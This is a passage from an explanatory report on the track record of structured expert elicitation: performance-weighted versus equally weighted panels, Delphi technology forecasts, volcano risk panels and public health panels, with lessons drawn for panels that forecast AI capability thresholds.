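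Calibration gives a stronger reason to average probabilities rather than quantiles. Averaging the experts' quantiles produced a calibration score below 0.05 in 18 of the 33 studies that Colson and Cooke examined, while averaging their probabilities with equal weights did so in only one. An AI panel would probably gain more by switching from averaging quantiles to averaging probabilities than by adding performance weights.

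### Shuffling the experts

Performance weights make sense only if some experts are reliably better than others. If the high scorers were just lucky, their weights would not help on the next question. Cooke and colleagues tested this by randomly shuffling the answers to each seed question within each panel, which created imaginary experts who each had a mixture of different people's answers. They did this 1,000 times for each of the 49 studies. If differences in score were only luck, the real panels should have looked like the shuffled ones.

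One measure was the average calibration score of a panel's members, which is higher when good answers are concentrated in a few people. In 20 studies, the real panel scored higher than 95% of versions in which its members' answers were shuffled among them. Chance alone would produce that result in two or three studies. From the full results, Cooke and colleagues estimate that luck could explain the differences between experts in about one panel in five.

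Shuffling reproduced the very low scores less readily than the very high ones. This suggests that seed questions are better for identifying bad forecasters than for finding the best one, which favours using them only to exclude experts who fail.

Equal weights can do as well as performance weights even when experts really differ, although Cooke and colleagues also argue that they cannot. Suppose one expert's dates are always two years too early and another's are always three years too late. The first expert is always more accurate, but the average of their dates is only half a year late, closer than either expert's.

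Real differences between experts can also be too hard to measure with the seeds available. A 2018 panel on ice sheets had 20 experts and 16 seeds, which allow 560 training sets of 13. Eight experts received weight from at least one training set, and for seven of them the weight ranged from zero to 100% depending on which three seeds the researchers left out. Cooke and colleagues accept that cross-validation supports the weighting method in general but not the particular weights from any one panel.

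### Weights, discussion and plain averaging

IDEA panels normally use equal weights after their discussion. In *Weighting and aggregating expert ecological judgments* (2020), Victoria Hemming, Anca Hanea, Terry Walshe and Mark Burgman tested what performance weights add. They found that Cooke's weights can improve on the plain average of an IDEA panel, but that an improvement can't be counted on in advance. They see validation as the main benefit of seed questions, because the analyst can check which pool represents the uncertainty best, even if that is the equally weighted one. They leave decision-makers to judge whether the gain is worth the work.

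Discussion has somewhat more consistent support, including the gain in accuracy that Hanea and colleagues found in geopolitical forecasts. Williams and colleagues compared discussion with weighting on one panel that was helping to plan a trial of a diagnostic test for motor neurone disease. The experts answered seed questions alone, and the researchers pooled their answers with equal weights and with Cooke's weights. The experts also answered the same questions as a group under SHELF, in which experts agree on one distribution. All three methods beat the individual experts, and SHELF did best.

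This is a single panel, and some of SHELF's advantage may have come from giving the experts more time with the questions. But no comparison on IDEA data suggests that weights can replace discussion. An organiser with time for only one should probably choose discussion and, if possible, add a few seed questions to check the result.

### From seeds to targets

In all these tests, the held-back seeds came from the same set as the seeds that determined the weights. The same analysts wrote both, often about the same kind of quantity, and the same experts answered both on the same occasion. Those experts also answer the target questions on that occasion, but different people may have written the target questions, which may concern a different kind of quantity. Cooke and colleagues concede that the results might not extend to the targets if the differences between experts arise from something particular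 to the seeds. The scores also rely on the assumption that seeds are independent, and Calleo found that even moderate dependence would noticeably shift the weights in a substantial minority of 45 published studies.

Analysts occasionally learn the answers to the target questions. In the Dutch office-rent study, the seeds were rent indices for large cities and the targets were rents for the investment firm's own buildings, which the firm knew a year later. Cooke and Goossens scored the seeds and targets together. The best expert, who had all the weight, had a calibration score of 0.82, while the equally weighted combination scored 0.005. Yet the equally weighted medians were slightly closer to the true values. The result is encouraging for performance weights, but the targets were very similar to the seeds.

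In the space debris panel, the seed questions were a very poor match for the target questions. The seeds were about how many tracked pieces of debris had entered orbit in each year from 1961 to 1986, while the targets were about the amount of debris over the next ten years. The experts did not know the yearly figures and answered as if the number had grown steadily, when it had varied randomly. Cross-validation could not have exposed this mismatch, because any seeds held back would have been just as irrelevant as the rest.

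In a study of Dutch dikes, the seeds and targets were both ratios of predicted to measured water levels. But the seeds covered levels about two metres above the baseline, while the targets covered levels more than 3.5 metres above it, where the experts had to extrapolate. An AI panel would have to extrapolate much further if its seeds were next month's benchmark scores and its target was the date a laboratory trial will first show a large uplift. Cross-validation could establish that weights based on some benchmark questions improve forecasts of others, but it would provide no evidence about whether they improve the forecast of the trial date.

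Beating equal weights also doesn't show that a forecast is good. Cooke and Goossens describe a panel that forecast the opening level of the Amsterdam stock exchange from the previous day's close. Performance weights gave a combined score of 0.48, compared with 0.20 for equal weights, but the experts still could not predict the opening level any better than a simple historical average.

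## Engineering and technology forecasts checked against outcomes

Engineers sometimes write down a forecast, run the test and learn the result within weeks. Forecasts of new technology take decades to check, but many of the predicted dates have now passed.

### An embankment loaded until it failed

From 1968, a 40-foot highway embankment stood on 120 feet of soft clay near Boston. According to *Undrained Deformation Behavior of Partially Consolidated Boston Blue Clay*, the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and the state's public works department planned to test methods of predicting an embankment's stability by piling more fill on one stretch in the summer of 1974 until it collapsed.

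In a study that Mary Ellen Hynes and Erik Vanmarcke published in 1976, seven well-known engineering specialists each estimated how much extra fill would make an embankment fail. Each also gave a range meant to have a 50% chance of containing the answer. The embankment failed after about 19 feet of extra fill, which was outside all seven ranges.

If each range had a 50% chance of containing the outcome and the engineers' errors were independent, the chance of all seven missing would have been 1 in 128. But they were all forecasting the same number, so one unexpected property of the clay could have made them all miss. If their errors had been perfectly correlated, the chance of seven misses would have been 50%. The result is therefore weaker evidence of overconfidence than it would be if the errors were independent.

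The result is still worrying, because the engineers had much more favourable conditions for forecasting than an AI panel does. They had soil measurements and a well-tested theory, and the outcome did not depend on human decisions.

### Nuclear accidents are too rare to check

The nuclear industry has run some of the most careful elicitations, but hardly any of their main results can be tested. NUREG-1150, which the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission published in 1990, estimated the risk of severe accidents at five American power plants. Critics had attacked the informal judgments in a 1987 draft, so the commission trained its experts in probability, questioned them separately, recorded their reasons and weighted their judgments equally.

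For the Surry plant in Virginia, the study put the average frequency of core damage from faults inside the plant at about 4 in 100,000 per year. If every US reactor had the same rate, we would expect 0.14 accidents in the roughly 3,600 reactor-years since 1990, with an 87% chance of none. None has happened, but a rate ten times as high would still have given a 24% chance of none, so the record can't rule out even a tenfold underestimate.

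The 2011 meltdowns at Fukushima in Japan do not show whether the Surry figure was right either, because a tsunami caused them and the figure covers only faults that begin inside the plant. They illustrate how much a risk estimate depends on which causes the analyst includes.

In the 1990s the US commission and the European Commission jointly asked expert panels how a radioactive plume from an accident would spread, settle on the ground, enter food and affect health. The organisers asked about quantities that could in principle be measured, such as the concentration of a substance at a given distance downwind, so they could use field experiments as seed questions. The soil panel on which all four experts failed was part of this programme. Other panels did much better, although the organisers prepared them all with similar care.

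NUREG-1829, published in 2008, used 12 experts to estimate how often reactor pipes of different sizes would break. Analysts can compare the estimates for the smallest breaks with operating history, because thin tubes in steam generators have burst several times. The estimates for the largest pipes depend heavily on how the analyst combines the experts' answers. If one expert gives a frequency of 1 in 10,000 per year and another gives 1 in a million, their ordinary average is about 1 in 20,000, and their geometric mean, the kind of average the study preferred, is 1 in 100,000. Outcomes are unlikely to show which is closer, because no reactor has ever had a break in one of its largest pipes.

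Panels on catastrophic biological attacks are in the same position. Analysts can test some of the inputs, such as how well novices do in a laboratory, but experts can still combine an accurate input incorrectly with everything else.

### Energy costs and trend lines

Forecasts of energy technology costs are easier to check because the costs change every year and are recorded. In *Comparing expert elicitation and model-based probabilistic technology cost forecasts*, Meng, Way and colleagues (2021) took six energy technologies with both elicited forecasts and recorded costs. They worked out what simple statistical models would have forecast at various past dates, and compared both kinds of forecast with actual costs in 2019.

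The models use one of two rules. Moore's law, in its general form, assumes that cost falls by about the same percentage every year. Wright's law ties cost to experience instead:

cost = a × (total amount ever produced)^(−b)

Here a and b are constants that the analyst estimates from past data. If b is 0.32, for example, cost falls by 20% each time total production doubles.

The models' ranges captured the 2019 costs more often than the experts' ranges did, and the models' medians were closer to those costs. The experts also generally gave narrower ranges than the models when forecasting costs for 2030, which suggests that overconfidence was part of the problem. But all the methods, including the models, underestimated progress in almost every technology.

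A trend model can produce a surprisingly wide range. In the simplest version of Moore's law, the logarithm of cost changes each year by a constant amount plus a random shock. If σ is the standard deviation of the shocks, an analyst with m years of data who forecasts h years ahead has an error with this variance:

variance = σ² × (h + h²/m)

The first term comes from future shocks, and the second from uncertainty about the true trend. If the logarithm of cost has fallen by an average of 0.10 a year over 20 years, with a σ of 0.15, the central forecast for ten years ahead is 37% of today's cost, and the 90% range runs from 14% to 96%. Few experts would give a range that wide, although it follows from ordinary past variation.

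Meng and colleagues' comparison somewhat favours the models, because the researchers chose the models after it was clear that several of these costs had fallen steadily. However, there is broader support for extrapolating from a long record. *Empirically grounded technology forecasts and the energy transition* uses methods of this kind, which its authors had checked against the past costs of more than 50 technologies. It also reports that most large models of energy and the economy have overestimated the costs of renewable energy and underestimated how fast people would install it, so using a model was not enough to produce a good forecast.

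Wind power forecasts show a similar pattern. Ryan Wiser and colleagues surveyed specialists in 2015 and again in 2020, and costs fell much faster between the surveys than the first group had expected. *Expert elicitation survey predicts 37% to 49% declines in wind energy costs* reports that experts in the second survey forecast costs for 2050 that were about half those forecast in 2015. Such a large revision within five years suggests that the first survey was a poor guide to 2050, though this can't be confirmed until then. The error did not stay in the same direction, because higher interest rates and material prices pushed up the cost of wind power after 2021, especially offshore.

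Overestimating a future cost is the same mistake as predicting too late a date for the cost to fall to a given level. An expert who expects a cost to fall by 5% a year will predict that it halves in 13.5 years. If it falls by 10% a year, it halves in 6.6 years.

### RAND's forecasts from 1964

Delphi's best-known technology forecast erred mostly in the other direction. For *Report on a Long-Range Forecasting Study* (1964), Gordon and Helmer approached about 150 people, and 82 answered at least one questionnaire. About half were RAND staff or consultants. Six panels, on subjects from space to automation, each received four questionnaires about two months apart.

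The table compares some of their dates with what happened.

| Event | Median date | Middle half of answers | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Widely accepted drugs that change personality | 1983 | 1980–2000 | Depends on which drugs count |
| Power from nuclear fusion | 1986 | 1980–2000 | Not yet |
| Machine that scores above 150 on IQ tests | 1990 | 1984–2000 | Not before the 2020s |
| Control of regional weather | 1990 | 1987–2000 | Not yet |
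| General immunisation against bacteria and viruses | 1994 | 1983–2000 | Not yet |
| Correction of some hereditary defects | 2000 | 1990–2010 | First clear success in 2000 |

The space panel's median date for landing people on the Moon was between 1968 and 1970, and the landing came in 1969. The panel also expected a permanent lunar base and crewed flights past Mars and Venus by 1984, and people on Mars by 2000, but none of these has happened. Gordon and Helmer attributed the panel's close agreement about the next 15 years to the space programme's firm timetable. That timetable did not last, as NASA's share of federal spending fell from more than 4% in the mid-1960s to about 1% in 1975.

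The question about IQ tests is the closest to a modern AI forecast, and the panel's answers became less accurate as they converged. In the first round, at least a quarter of the panel answered "never". After the organisers reworded the question, the middle half of the answers ran from 1985 to 2025, with a median of 1995. In the last round, the middle half ran from 1984 to 2000, with a median of 1990. Such a score first became plausible in the 2020s, which the earlier range included but the final range missed by more than twenty years.

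On the repeated questions, the range containing the middle half of the answers typically narrowed to five eighths of its original width, though clearer wording may account for some of this.

### How to score a forecast that half came true

Helmer (1977), in *The Utility of Long-Term Forecasting*, defended this kind of work by citing Robert Ament's 1970 review of earlier Delphi forecasts. Ament found that about 60% of the events given a 60% chance of occurring by the time of the review had occurred. That is good calibration, but Helmer was one of Delphi's inventors, and by 1970 Ament could check only the first few years of the 1964 study, which included the part of the space programme that was already under way.

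The 1964 forecasts can now be tested more strictly, because Gordon and Helmer asked three of the panels for the date by which an event was 90% likely as well as the date by which it was 50% likely. The 90% date was typically 1.8 times as far away as the 50% date. The median forecast for fusion power was 22 years, so this ratio puts the 90% date at about 2004.

By this rule, the 90% dates of all 18 scientific breakthroughs with medians before 2000 have passed, so a well-calibrated panel should have at most about two failures. Fusion, weather control and general immunisation are clear failures, and a total of three would be unremarkable. Another three are debatable, including a simpler theory of particles and "lasers" that emit both X-rays and gamma rays. If those also count as failures, the total would be six in 18, which would be poor calibration.

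In a later handbook chapter, Theodore Gordon made what he called a cursory list of 13 forecasts that were on target and five big misses. That is a 72% success rate, but he ignored the dates. For example, he counted automatic translation as a success, although the panels had expected it to help people communicate around the world by 1984, decades before it worked well enough. In *How Accurate Were Predictions for the Future?*, Bauman (2020) also scored the forecasts informally for RAND and found a similar mix of hits and misses.

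Even when a predicted technology clearly succeeds, its arrival can be dated in more than one way. The panel's median date for correcting hereditary defects was 2000. That year, French doctors reported that gene therapy had corrected an inherited immune disorder in infants, which would make the forecast exactly right. If the question meant an approved treatment, the forecast would be 12 years too early, because European regulators first approved a gene therapy in 2012.

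### Japan's surveys and the meaning of "realised"

Japan has the longest record of this kind. Its government has commissioned a national Delphi survey about every five years since 1971, and each survey asks specialists when hundreds of developments will occur over roughly the next 30 years. Groups of experts later reviewed the first five surveys, which covered 4,320 topics. Yokoo (2011) reports in *Have Past Foresight exercises been able to correctly indicate future directions?* that about 70% of the topics had been realised.

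This figure includes topics that were only partly realised. The next table, from the Institute for Future Engineering's *Study about the realization rate of the Delphi survey* (2011), gives the status of each survey's topics about 20 years after the survey.

| Survey | Fully realised | Partly realised | Not realised |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1971 | 28% | 36% | 36% |
| 1977 | 21% | 63% | 16% |
| 1982 | 20% | 51% | 29% |
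| 1987 | 16% | 55% | 29% |
| 1992 | 10% | 58% | 32% |

The 1992 survey's success rate is 68% if partly realised topics count as successes and 10% if they do not. The 1977 survey has the highest rate under the looser definition, and the 1971 survey has the highest under the stricter one.

A rating of "partly realised" could mean very little. In 1992 the experts forecast that by 2017 there would be artificial intelligence that imitates the brain's thought processes. In 2009 the assessors rated this as partly realised, though many AI researchers at the time would have disagreed. The institute's *Survey on the status of realization of future science and technology* (2023) describes a more careful review of the 1990s surveys, in which the assessors also searched for public evidence that a topic had been realised.

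These percentages don't measure whether the dates were right. The assessors did not compare forecast years with actual ones, because they often could not say exactly when a development had occurred. A technology forecast for 1985 that arrived in 2005 therefore counts as a success in a review from 2009. Some topics also count as failures even though their forecast dates fell after the review, so the experts could still have been right about them.

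Some forecasts had the right idea but failed because their wording specified the wrong technology. The 1992 experts expected ISDN, a type of telephone network, to connect almost every country by 2004. The assessors marked this as unrealised because another technology, in effect the internet, had taken ISDN's place. The 1987 experts expected electronic newspapers to be in wide use by 2001, but the question specified delivery by satellite or broadcast. A question about dangerous AI capabilities should therefore describe what a person can do with the system, without specifying the kind of model.

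### Early in some fields, late in others

Yokoo reports that about 20 years after each survey, 20% to 30% of the topics forecast for later dates had already been at least partly realised. In the 1992 survey, the share was much higher for life science, where 29 of the 46 topics forecast for after 2010 had arrived by the end of 2009, compared with only one or two each in energy and space.

Thirteen topics arrived more than five years early, nine of them in life science or medicine. The assessors rated all 13 as only partly realised, so none counts as early if arrival requires full realisation.

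Cloning is a clearer example. In a survey just before February 1997, experts predicted 2015 for cloning livestock from body cells. That month, scientists in Scotland announced that they had already done it with Dolly the sheep. The experts of 1971 had been closer, predicting 2000 for a similar technique in laboratory animals. Yokoo's explanation is that a median can hide the few people who see a breakthrough coming.

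The forecast dates for other medical goals kept moving later. Experts in the 1977 survey expected a way to stop cancers from spreading to be found by 1993. The 1982 survey, which put the question to two panels, gave 1999 and 2003, and the 1992 survey gave 2007 and 2011. The 2009 survey gave 2023 for a drug that could do this. Each time the experts thought success was roughly 15 to 20 years away, so repeating the survey updated the date without making the forecast more reliable.

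Fields are hard to compare directly because some questions are harder than others. But the pattern resembles that of the 1964 study, in which ambitious space projects and fusion came much later than forecast or not at all. *Should we trust the oracle?* (1977) followed up with participants in a 1969 Delphi forecast and found that their forecasts had been too optimistic. Experts on solar and wind power were too pessimistic, while forecasters in a 2022 tournament were too optimistic about hydrogen costs and carbon capture.

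Experts therefore do not have one bias that an analyst can correct everywhere. Experts gave dates that were too late for solar power, but an analyst who moved the 1964 IQ-test forecast earlier to correct for that bias would have made it less accurate.

But experts in the same field often make the same errors, and none of the three elicitation procedures can be relied on to correct an error the whole panel shares.

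Older forecasts of computing are somewhat encouraging. Muehlhauser (2016), in *Evaluation of Some Technology Forecasts from "The Year 2000"*, examined 100 innovations that Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener had called very likely in 1967. About 45% came true by 2000, although the wording implied a success rate of 90% to 95%. Richard Albright, who had the list assessed in 2002, found that about 80% of the forecasts on computers and communication were right. Kahn and Wiener did not use Delphi, and they may have done well on computing partly because computer chips improved steadily, which gave them a trend to follow.

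*The accuracy of technological forecasts, 1890–1940* (Wise, 1976) compared predictions by Americans with what happened. Fewer than half had come true or were coming true, and specialists in a subject did no better than other people. Predictions about the effects of technology were significantly less accurate than predictions about the technology itself. If the same holds for AI, a panel's forecast of when AI will reach a capability deserves more trust than its forecast of when any resulting harm will occur.

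### When extrapolation wins

Extrapolation also did better than the experts on one question in the 1964 study. The population panel expected 5.1 billion people in 2000, and its middle range was entirely below the curve Gordon and Helmer drew by extending past growth. The actual figure was about 6.1 billion. Constant growth of 2% a year, close to the rate at the time, would have given 6.4 billion.

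The panel correctly predicted that population growth would slow, but was wrong about when. Extending the same 2% growth rate to 2026 gives 10.8 billion people, when there are about 8.3 billion, so the trend line was the better forecast over 37 years but is badly wrong after 63.

Anyone who extrapolated from the progress of the 1960s would have made the same mistake as the space panel and predicted people on Mars before 2000. That progress depended on money that the US government stopped spending. Extrapolation also could not have given a date for fusion power or a general vaccine without a measure of how close researchers were. It works best when people have measured the same quantity for many years and the causes of its growth are likely to continue.

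Benchmark scores are the AI outcomes closest to that description, although they can't rise above 100%, and researchers often replace a test once models have mastered it. An organiser whose panel forecasts these scores should publish a trend forecast beside the panel's and score both for accuracy, but show the experts the trend only after they have made their first private estimates. Only a few trials so far have measured uplift to novices, and they used different tasks and models, so nobody can extrapolate a useful trend from them.

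## Expert panels on volcanoes

Most of the panels described so far answered their questions once. On the Caribbean island of Montserrat, scientists used Cooke's method on the same volcano for more than a decade, and two of them later checked the forecasts against what happened.

### From Guadeloupe to Montserrat

In 1976 a volcano on the French island of Guadeloupe showed signs of unrest, and the authorities evacuated people for several months. The eruption they feared never came, and the scientists, who had quarrelled in public, lost much of their credibility. In *Structured Elicitation of Expert Judgment for Probabilistic Hazard and Risk Assessment*, Aspinall (2006) writes that this led him and Gordon Woo to propose using Cooke's method in volcanic crises. In July 1995, soon after they published the idea, the Soufrière Hills volcano on Montserrat began its first eruption in about 400 years.

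The eruption led to the evacuation of about 60% of the island and had cost more than a billion US dollars by 2001, according to Aspinall, Sparks and Wadge (2009) in *Risk assessment at the Soufrière Hills volcano, Montserrat*. The main danger came from pyroclastic flows, avalanches of hot gas and ash that kill almost everyone in their path. On Montserrat they mostly started when part of the growing lava dome collapsed.

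The whole monitoring team took part in the elicitations, including local technicians. Aspinall thinks a traditional scientific hierarchy would have ignored the technicians' views. He also values the partial confidentiality, because people hesitate to state an unpopular opinion openly when lives depend on it. According to Resources' *The Cooke Method* (2010), he later argued in *Nature* that forcing experts to agree can backfire and that it is better to quantify their uncertainty.

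The organisers hurriedly wrote a small set of seed questions during the first weeks. These included what percentage of deaths from volcanoes worldwide pyroclastic flows had caused, and how much a well-known evacuation had cost. More than 70 people worked on the monitoring over the next decade, and nearly all of them answered these questions. The organisers wanted to test judgment about volcanic hazards rather than scientific knowledge, but someone who estimates the cost of an old evacuation well may still forecast a dome collapse poorly.

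The standard formula would have given the best scorer 48,000 times the weight of the worst. Aspinall shows that an analyst can shrink this ratio to 27 to 1 by scoring the test as if it had only a third as many seed questions. He defends the adjustment mainly as a way to get weights that the people involved will accept. Calleo has since added the statistical reason that seed questions with a common cause contain less information than the same number of independent ones. The adjustment also makes the pooled forecast wider, because experts with extreme answers keep more influence.

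### From probabilities to evacuation zones

In June 1997 a pyroclastic flow killed nineteen people inside the exclusion zone on Montserrat. A formal risk assessment panel began work that December, and a committee appointed by the British government replaced it in 2003. *Risk assessment case history* (Aspinall and Wadge, 2015) reports that the committee usually met every six months, reviewed the observatory's data and computer models, and gave probabilities for 10 to 30 scenarios, typically over the next 12 months.

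In a typical question from Aspinall (2013), *Some Case Histories of Expert Elicitation*, experts estimated the chance that the next significant development would be a return of flowing lava within a year. The pooled answer was 34%, with a range from 6% to 66%. Analysts used such answers in a simulation of casualties to estimate the annual risk of death for people in each zone and how much that risk would fall if the authorities extended the evacuated area.

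The influence of these numbers on evacuations is hard to judge. The hazard level was the main cue for protective measures, and the observatory, rather than the committee, recommended changes to it. The authorities never formally explained to the committee why they moved a boundary, and nobody had decided in advance how much risk was tolerable. Aspinall and Wadge can trace few if any decisions to specific advice, although most decisions were consistent with the risks the scientists had assessed.

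### How the forecasts scored

Aspinall and Wadge tested 110 of the scenario probabilities with the Brier skill score, which weather forecasters also use. The Brier score is the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, counted as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. The skill score compares it with the Brier score of a baseline forecast:

skill = 1 − (panel's Brier score)/(baseline's Brier score)

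A perfect forecast has a skill of 1, and a forecast no better than the baseline has a skill of zero or less. Aspinall counted 84 forecasts with positive skill and 26 without. Of the 75 forecasts that mattered most for people's lives, 61 had positive skill, which is 81%, although both accounts print 83%. Of the other 35 forecasts, 23 had positive skill, or 66%.

The panel clearly did better than the baseline in most cases, but Aspinall and Wadge describe the baseline only as "uninformed", so it was probably easy to beat. Counting successes can also make a forecaster look better than they are when events are rare. Suppose a hazard occurs in 2 of 20 periods and the baseline always gives it a 10% chance. A forecaster who always says 5% beats the baseline in the 18 periods without the hazard, a success rate of 90%. But their Brier score over all 20 periods is 0.0925, slightly worse than the baseline's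 0.0900.

The 110 forecasts also amount to far fewer than 110 independent tests. They all concern one volcano, and a panel that meets every six months and forecasts a year ahead covers most periods twice, so one quiet year could make many forecasts look good at once.

Some of the failures concerned life-threatening scenarios, and Aspinall takes them as a sign that the panel was cautious. Caution may be the right policy for an evacuation, but an inflated probability is still a calibration error. It would be better for the experts to report the probability they believe and let the authorities add the safety margin.

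Aspinall and Wadge also report that no hazard surprised the scientists or was larger than their scenarios allowed. This is some evidence that the panel had thought of the right dangers, which a score for stated scenarios cannot measure. But Aspinall and Wadge belonged to the panel they were judging, and an outsider might have been stricter about what counted as a surprise.

The Montserrat record is evidence that a standing panel of volcanologists can forecast better than an uninformed guess. But the published scores do not compare performance weights with equal weights, so an organiser cannot use them to judge whether the seed questions helped.

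### Three kinds of question at Whakaari

A second record comes from Whakaari, or White Island, a volcano off the coast of New Zealand that was popular with tourists. GNS Science, which monitors the country's volcanoes, normally reviews them every week, and any member of the monitoring group can call an extra meeting after a significant change, according to 1News' *Court docs reveal alert level vote on day of Whakaari eruption* (2023). The scientists vote on an alert level, which describes the volcano's current state. They separately estimate the chance of an eruption, weighting each scientist's estimate equally and using no seed questions.

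On 2 December 2019, scientists monitoring New Zealand's Whakaari/White Island volcano estimated an 8–14% chance of an eruption reaching beyond the vent within four weeks. The lower figure was the median, so half the scientists had given 8% or less. The volcano erupted a week later while tourists were on the island, and 22 people died.

The eruption record since 2001 implied a chance of about 2% a month, so the scientists had recognised that the danger was several times higher than usual. A count that starts in 2011 and includes smaller eruptions gives about 5%, which makes their advantage over the record smaller. We can't tell from a single eruption whether 8%, 14% or 40% was the right number.

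The GNS scientists did worse after the eruption, when recovery teams needed to know whether it was safe to land. They first put the chance of another eruption within 24 hours at 40–60%. *Whakaari/White Island likelihood of future eruption* (Deligne, 2019) gave 35–50% on 14 December, and its 18 December update gave 20–40%. No second explosion came. If the low ends of these ranges had been right and each day independent, the chance of eight quiet days in a row would have been at most about 6%. But the days were not independent, because one mistaken belief about the magma could make every forecast that week wrong, so this counts as one miss rather than eight. The scientists may also have leaned towards high numbers to protect the recovery teams.

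The largest error came from an earlier experiment. Christophersen, Deligne and colleagues (2018), in *Bayesian Network Modeling and Expert Elicitation for Probabilistic Eruption Forecasting*, asked 11 experts, nine of them from the monitoring team, to supply the numbers for a model with 30 linked variables. The experts answered questions such as how likely a high rate of earthquakes would be if magma were rising, and the model calculated the chance of an eruption from their answers.

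The pooled estimate was a 28% chance each month of an eruption reaching beyond the crater, about 14 times the rate since 2001. Individual experts' answers implied chances from 3% to 81%. Whakaari had not erupted in the two years before the workshop. If the monthly chance were 28%, the probability of two years without such an eruption would be less than 1 in 2,000. Christophersen and colleagues urge caution about the results because the experts had too little time and had not agreed on what some of the variables meant.

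The same institute therefore gave a sensible answer to a question it asked regularly, an answer that looks too high when the same question covered an unfamiliar 24-hour period, and a very poor answer when a model assembled the forecast from dozens of unfamiliar judgments. Three cases are not many, but they suggest that experts' skill is specific to the questions they have practised. They also give reason for caution about AI risk models that multiply many elicited factors together. The final output of such a model needs to be checked against evidence, as the eruption record allowed here.

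### Panels that may never learn the answer

Volcanologists also use elicitation where they can expect no feedback. For Vesuvius, which last erupted in 1944, Aspinall reports a panel's estimates of the chance that pyroclastic flows would reach different areas in one type of eruption. For one area the median was 45%, with a range from 10% to 84%. *Development of a Bayesian event tree for short-term eruption onset forecasting* describes a workshop where 30 scientists chose the warning signs for a model of Taupō, a New Zealand volcano that last erupted about 1,800 years ago. The Montserrat panel could learn from its mistakes, so its record is weak evidence about the accuracy of these panels, even if they are as expert.

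The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein had long disagreed about expert intuition, but in 2009 they agreed on when to trust it. The situation must contain reliable cues, and the expert must have had long practice with prompt and clear feedback. Weather forecasters have both. In 1977 Allan Murphy and Robert Winkler reported that American forecasters' probabilities of rain closely matched how often it rained.

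The Montserrat panel averaged about eight scored forecasts a year, whereas a weather forecaster can learn the results of hundreds. The published scores do not separate early forecasts from late ones, so it is unclear whether the panel improved with practice.

### How an AI threshold compares

An AI panel could get as much feedback as the Montserrat panel if it forecast benchmark scores, but much less if it forecast uplift to novices. A panel forecasting the first catastrophic biological attack would get as little feedback as the Taupō scientists.

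The time horizons also differ. Montserrat's forecasts covered a year at most, and they lapsed as soon as something significant happened, because the experts had based the probabilities on conditions that no longer held. An AI panel could copy this rule and treat the release of a much stronger model as a significant event. Its forecasts might then last only a few months, judging by how fast OpenAI's models improved at hacking in late 2025. If the panel estimated that AI would reach a dangerous capability in several years, it would need to revise that date at every meeting, and it would need shorter-term forecasts to build up a track record.

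Volcanoes are more stable than AI, but their eruption rates can still change considerably. Whakaari's eruptions from 1976 to 2000 imply a 14% chance each month of one reaching beyond the crater, seven times the chance implied by its eruptions since then. Volcanologists can also use data from other volcanoes. *The Longevity of Lava Dome Eruptions* (2015) used a statistical model of such eruptions to estimate a 75.5% chance that the one on Montserrat would last at least another ten years, with a 90% range from 65% to 84%. A similar starting figure can't be calculated for AI because nobody has a list of earlier technologies that reached a biological or cyber threshold.

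The outcome is usually clearer for a volcano than for AI, and few people on an island will miss a large eruption. Whakaari erupted eight times between 2012 and 2016, and only half of those eruptions reached beyond the crater, but one sentence in the question can specify which ones count. The end of an eruption is less clear. *The Longevity of Lava Dome Eruptions* treated the eruption on Montserrat as ongoing, although no lava had emerged since February 2010. AI thresholds are often vaguer, and a model can pass one unnoticed.

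Evacuation makes forecasts of deaths hard to score, but it has no effect on when the dome collapses, so the Montserrat panel could still check its forecasts of the hazard itself. Aspinall and Wadge report that the volcano has killed nobody since June 1997, and they credit the restrictions on access. Several later flows travelled further towards populated areas and could easily have hurt people without those restrictions.

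Unlike a warning about a volcano, a warning about AI can change the hazard. A developer who expects its next model to pass a biological threshold might remove dangerous material from the training data. If the model then fell short of the threshold, the forecast would look wrong because the developer had acted on it. A panel can reduce this problem by stating what it assumes developers will do. For example, it can give one probability for the case where developers keep training models as they do now and another for the case where they take precautions. Only the forecast whose assumption comes true can be scored, so the panel will learn more slowly than one that forecasts eruptions.

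## Expert panels in public health

Some of the questions that public health agencies have asked expert panels are much easier to check than others. The number of reported COVID-19 cases was published every day, but nobody may ever measure how much of the world's diarrhoea comes from food.

### Foodborne disease

Most germs that people catch from food also spread in other ways, such as through water or contact with animals. To estimate how much illness food causes, the World Health Organization had to estimate how much of each disease came through each route. Most countries had no data on this, so in 2013 and 2014 it used Cooke's method to get estimates from experts. *World Health Organization Estimates of the Relative Contributions of Food* (Hald, Aspinall and colleagues, 2016) describes 19 panels of 6 to 15 people, drawn from 72 experts. Many experts answered only for certain regions, so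 the analysts had 112 different groupings of experts.

Each expert answered 10 to 15 seed questions, such as how many people per 100,000 in the European Union would have a laboratory-confirmed campylobacter infection in 2012. *Evaluation of a Performance-Based Expert Elicitation* (Aspinall, Cooke and colleagues, 2016) reports that only 4 of the 72 experts had a calibration score above 0.05. In other studies, 29% of experts did. Aspinall and his co-authors think the format was to blame, because the experts never met and neither they nor their interviewers had done this before. The experts with the narrowest intervals also tended to be the worst calibrated, so trusting the most confident experts would have been a mistake.

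Pooling the experts' estimates largely fixed the calibration but made the estimates less informative. The equally weighted pools had acceptable calibration scores, but their average information score was 0.51, compared with 1.56 for the individual experts. Weighting experts by performance raised the pools' average to 1.14, and only one of the 112 pools weighted this way, on lead, scored below 0.05 for calibration. However, the analysts scored the pools on the same seed questions that set the weights, because the panels overlapped too much for cross-validation. Even though this test favored performance weights, they beat equal weights in only 69% of the groupings, compared with 97% of panels in a set of earlier studies.

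Answering the seed questions was also a different task from answering the target questions. According to Hald and colleagues, the experts answered the seed questions by telephone without looking anything up, but had four weeks to answer the target questions and could consult any source.

For the European countries with the lowest mortality, the experts attributed 76% of campylobacter infections to food (95% range 44% to 93%). An earlier Dutch panel put the figure for the Netherlands at 42% (range 16% to 84%). Both estimates could be right, because the earlier one covers only the Netherlands. Hald and colleagues found no epidemiological study that divided illness among all routes of transmission, so they could not check their results against one. A panel that estimated what share of cyber attacks already depend on AI would have much the same problem.

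### Antibiotic resistance

Forecasts of antibiotic resistance are easier to check, because hospitals test bacteria every year. In autumn 2016, Colson, Megiddo and colleagues (2019) interviewed experts in France, Italy, Spain and the United Kingdom for *Quantifying uncertainty about future antimicrobial resistance*. The experts forecast what share of several kinds of bacteria would resist particular drugs in 2018, 2021 and 2026. The researchers weighted the experts by their performance on ten seed questions and compared the results with standard statistical forecasts based on data up to 2015.

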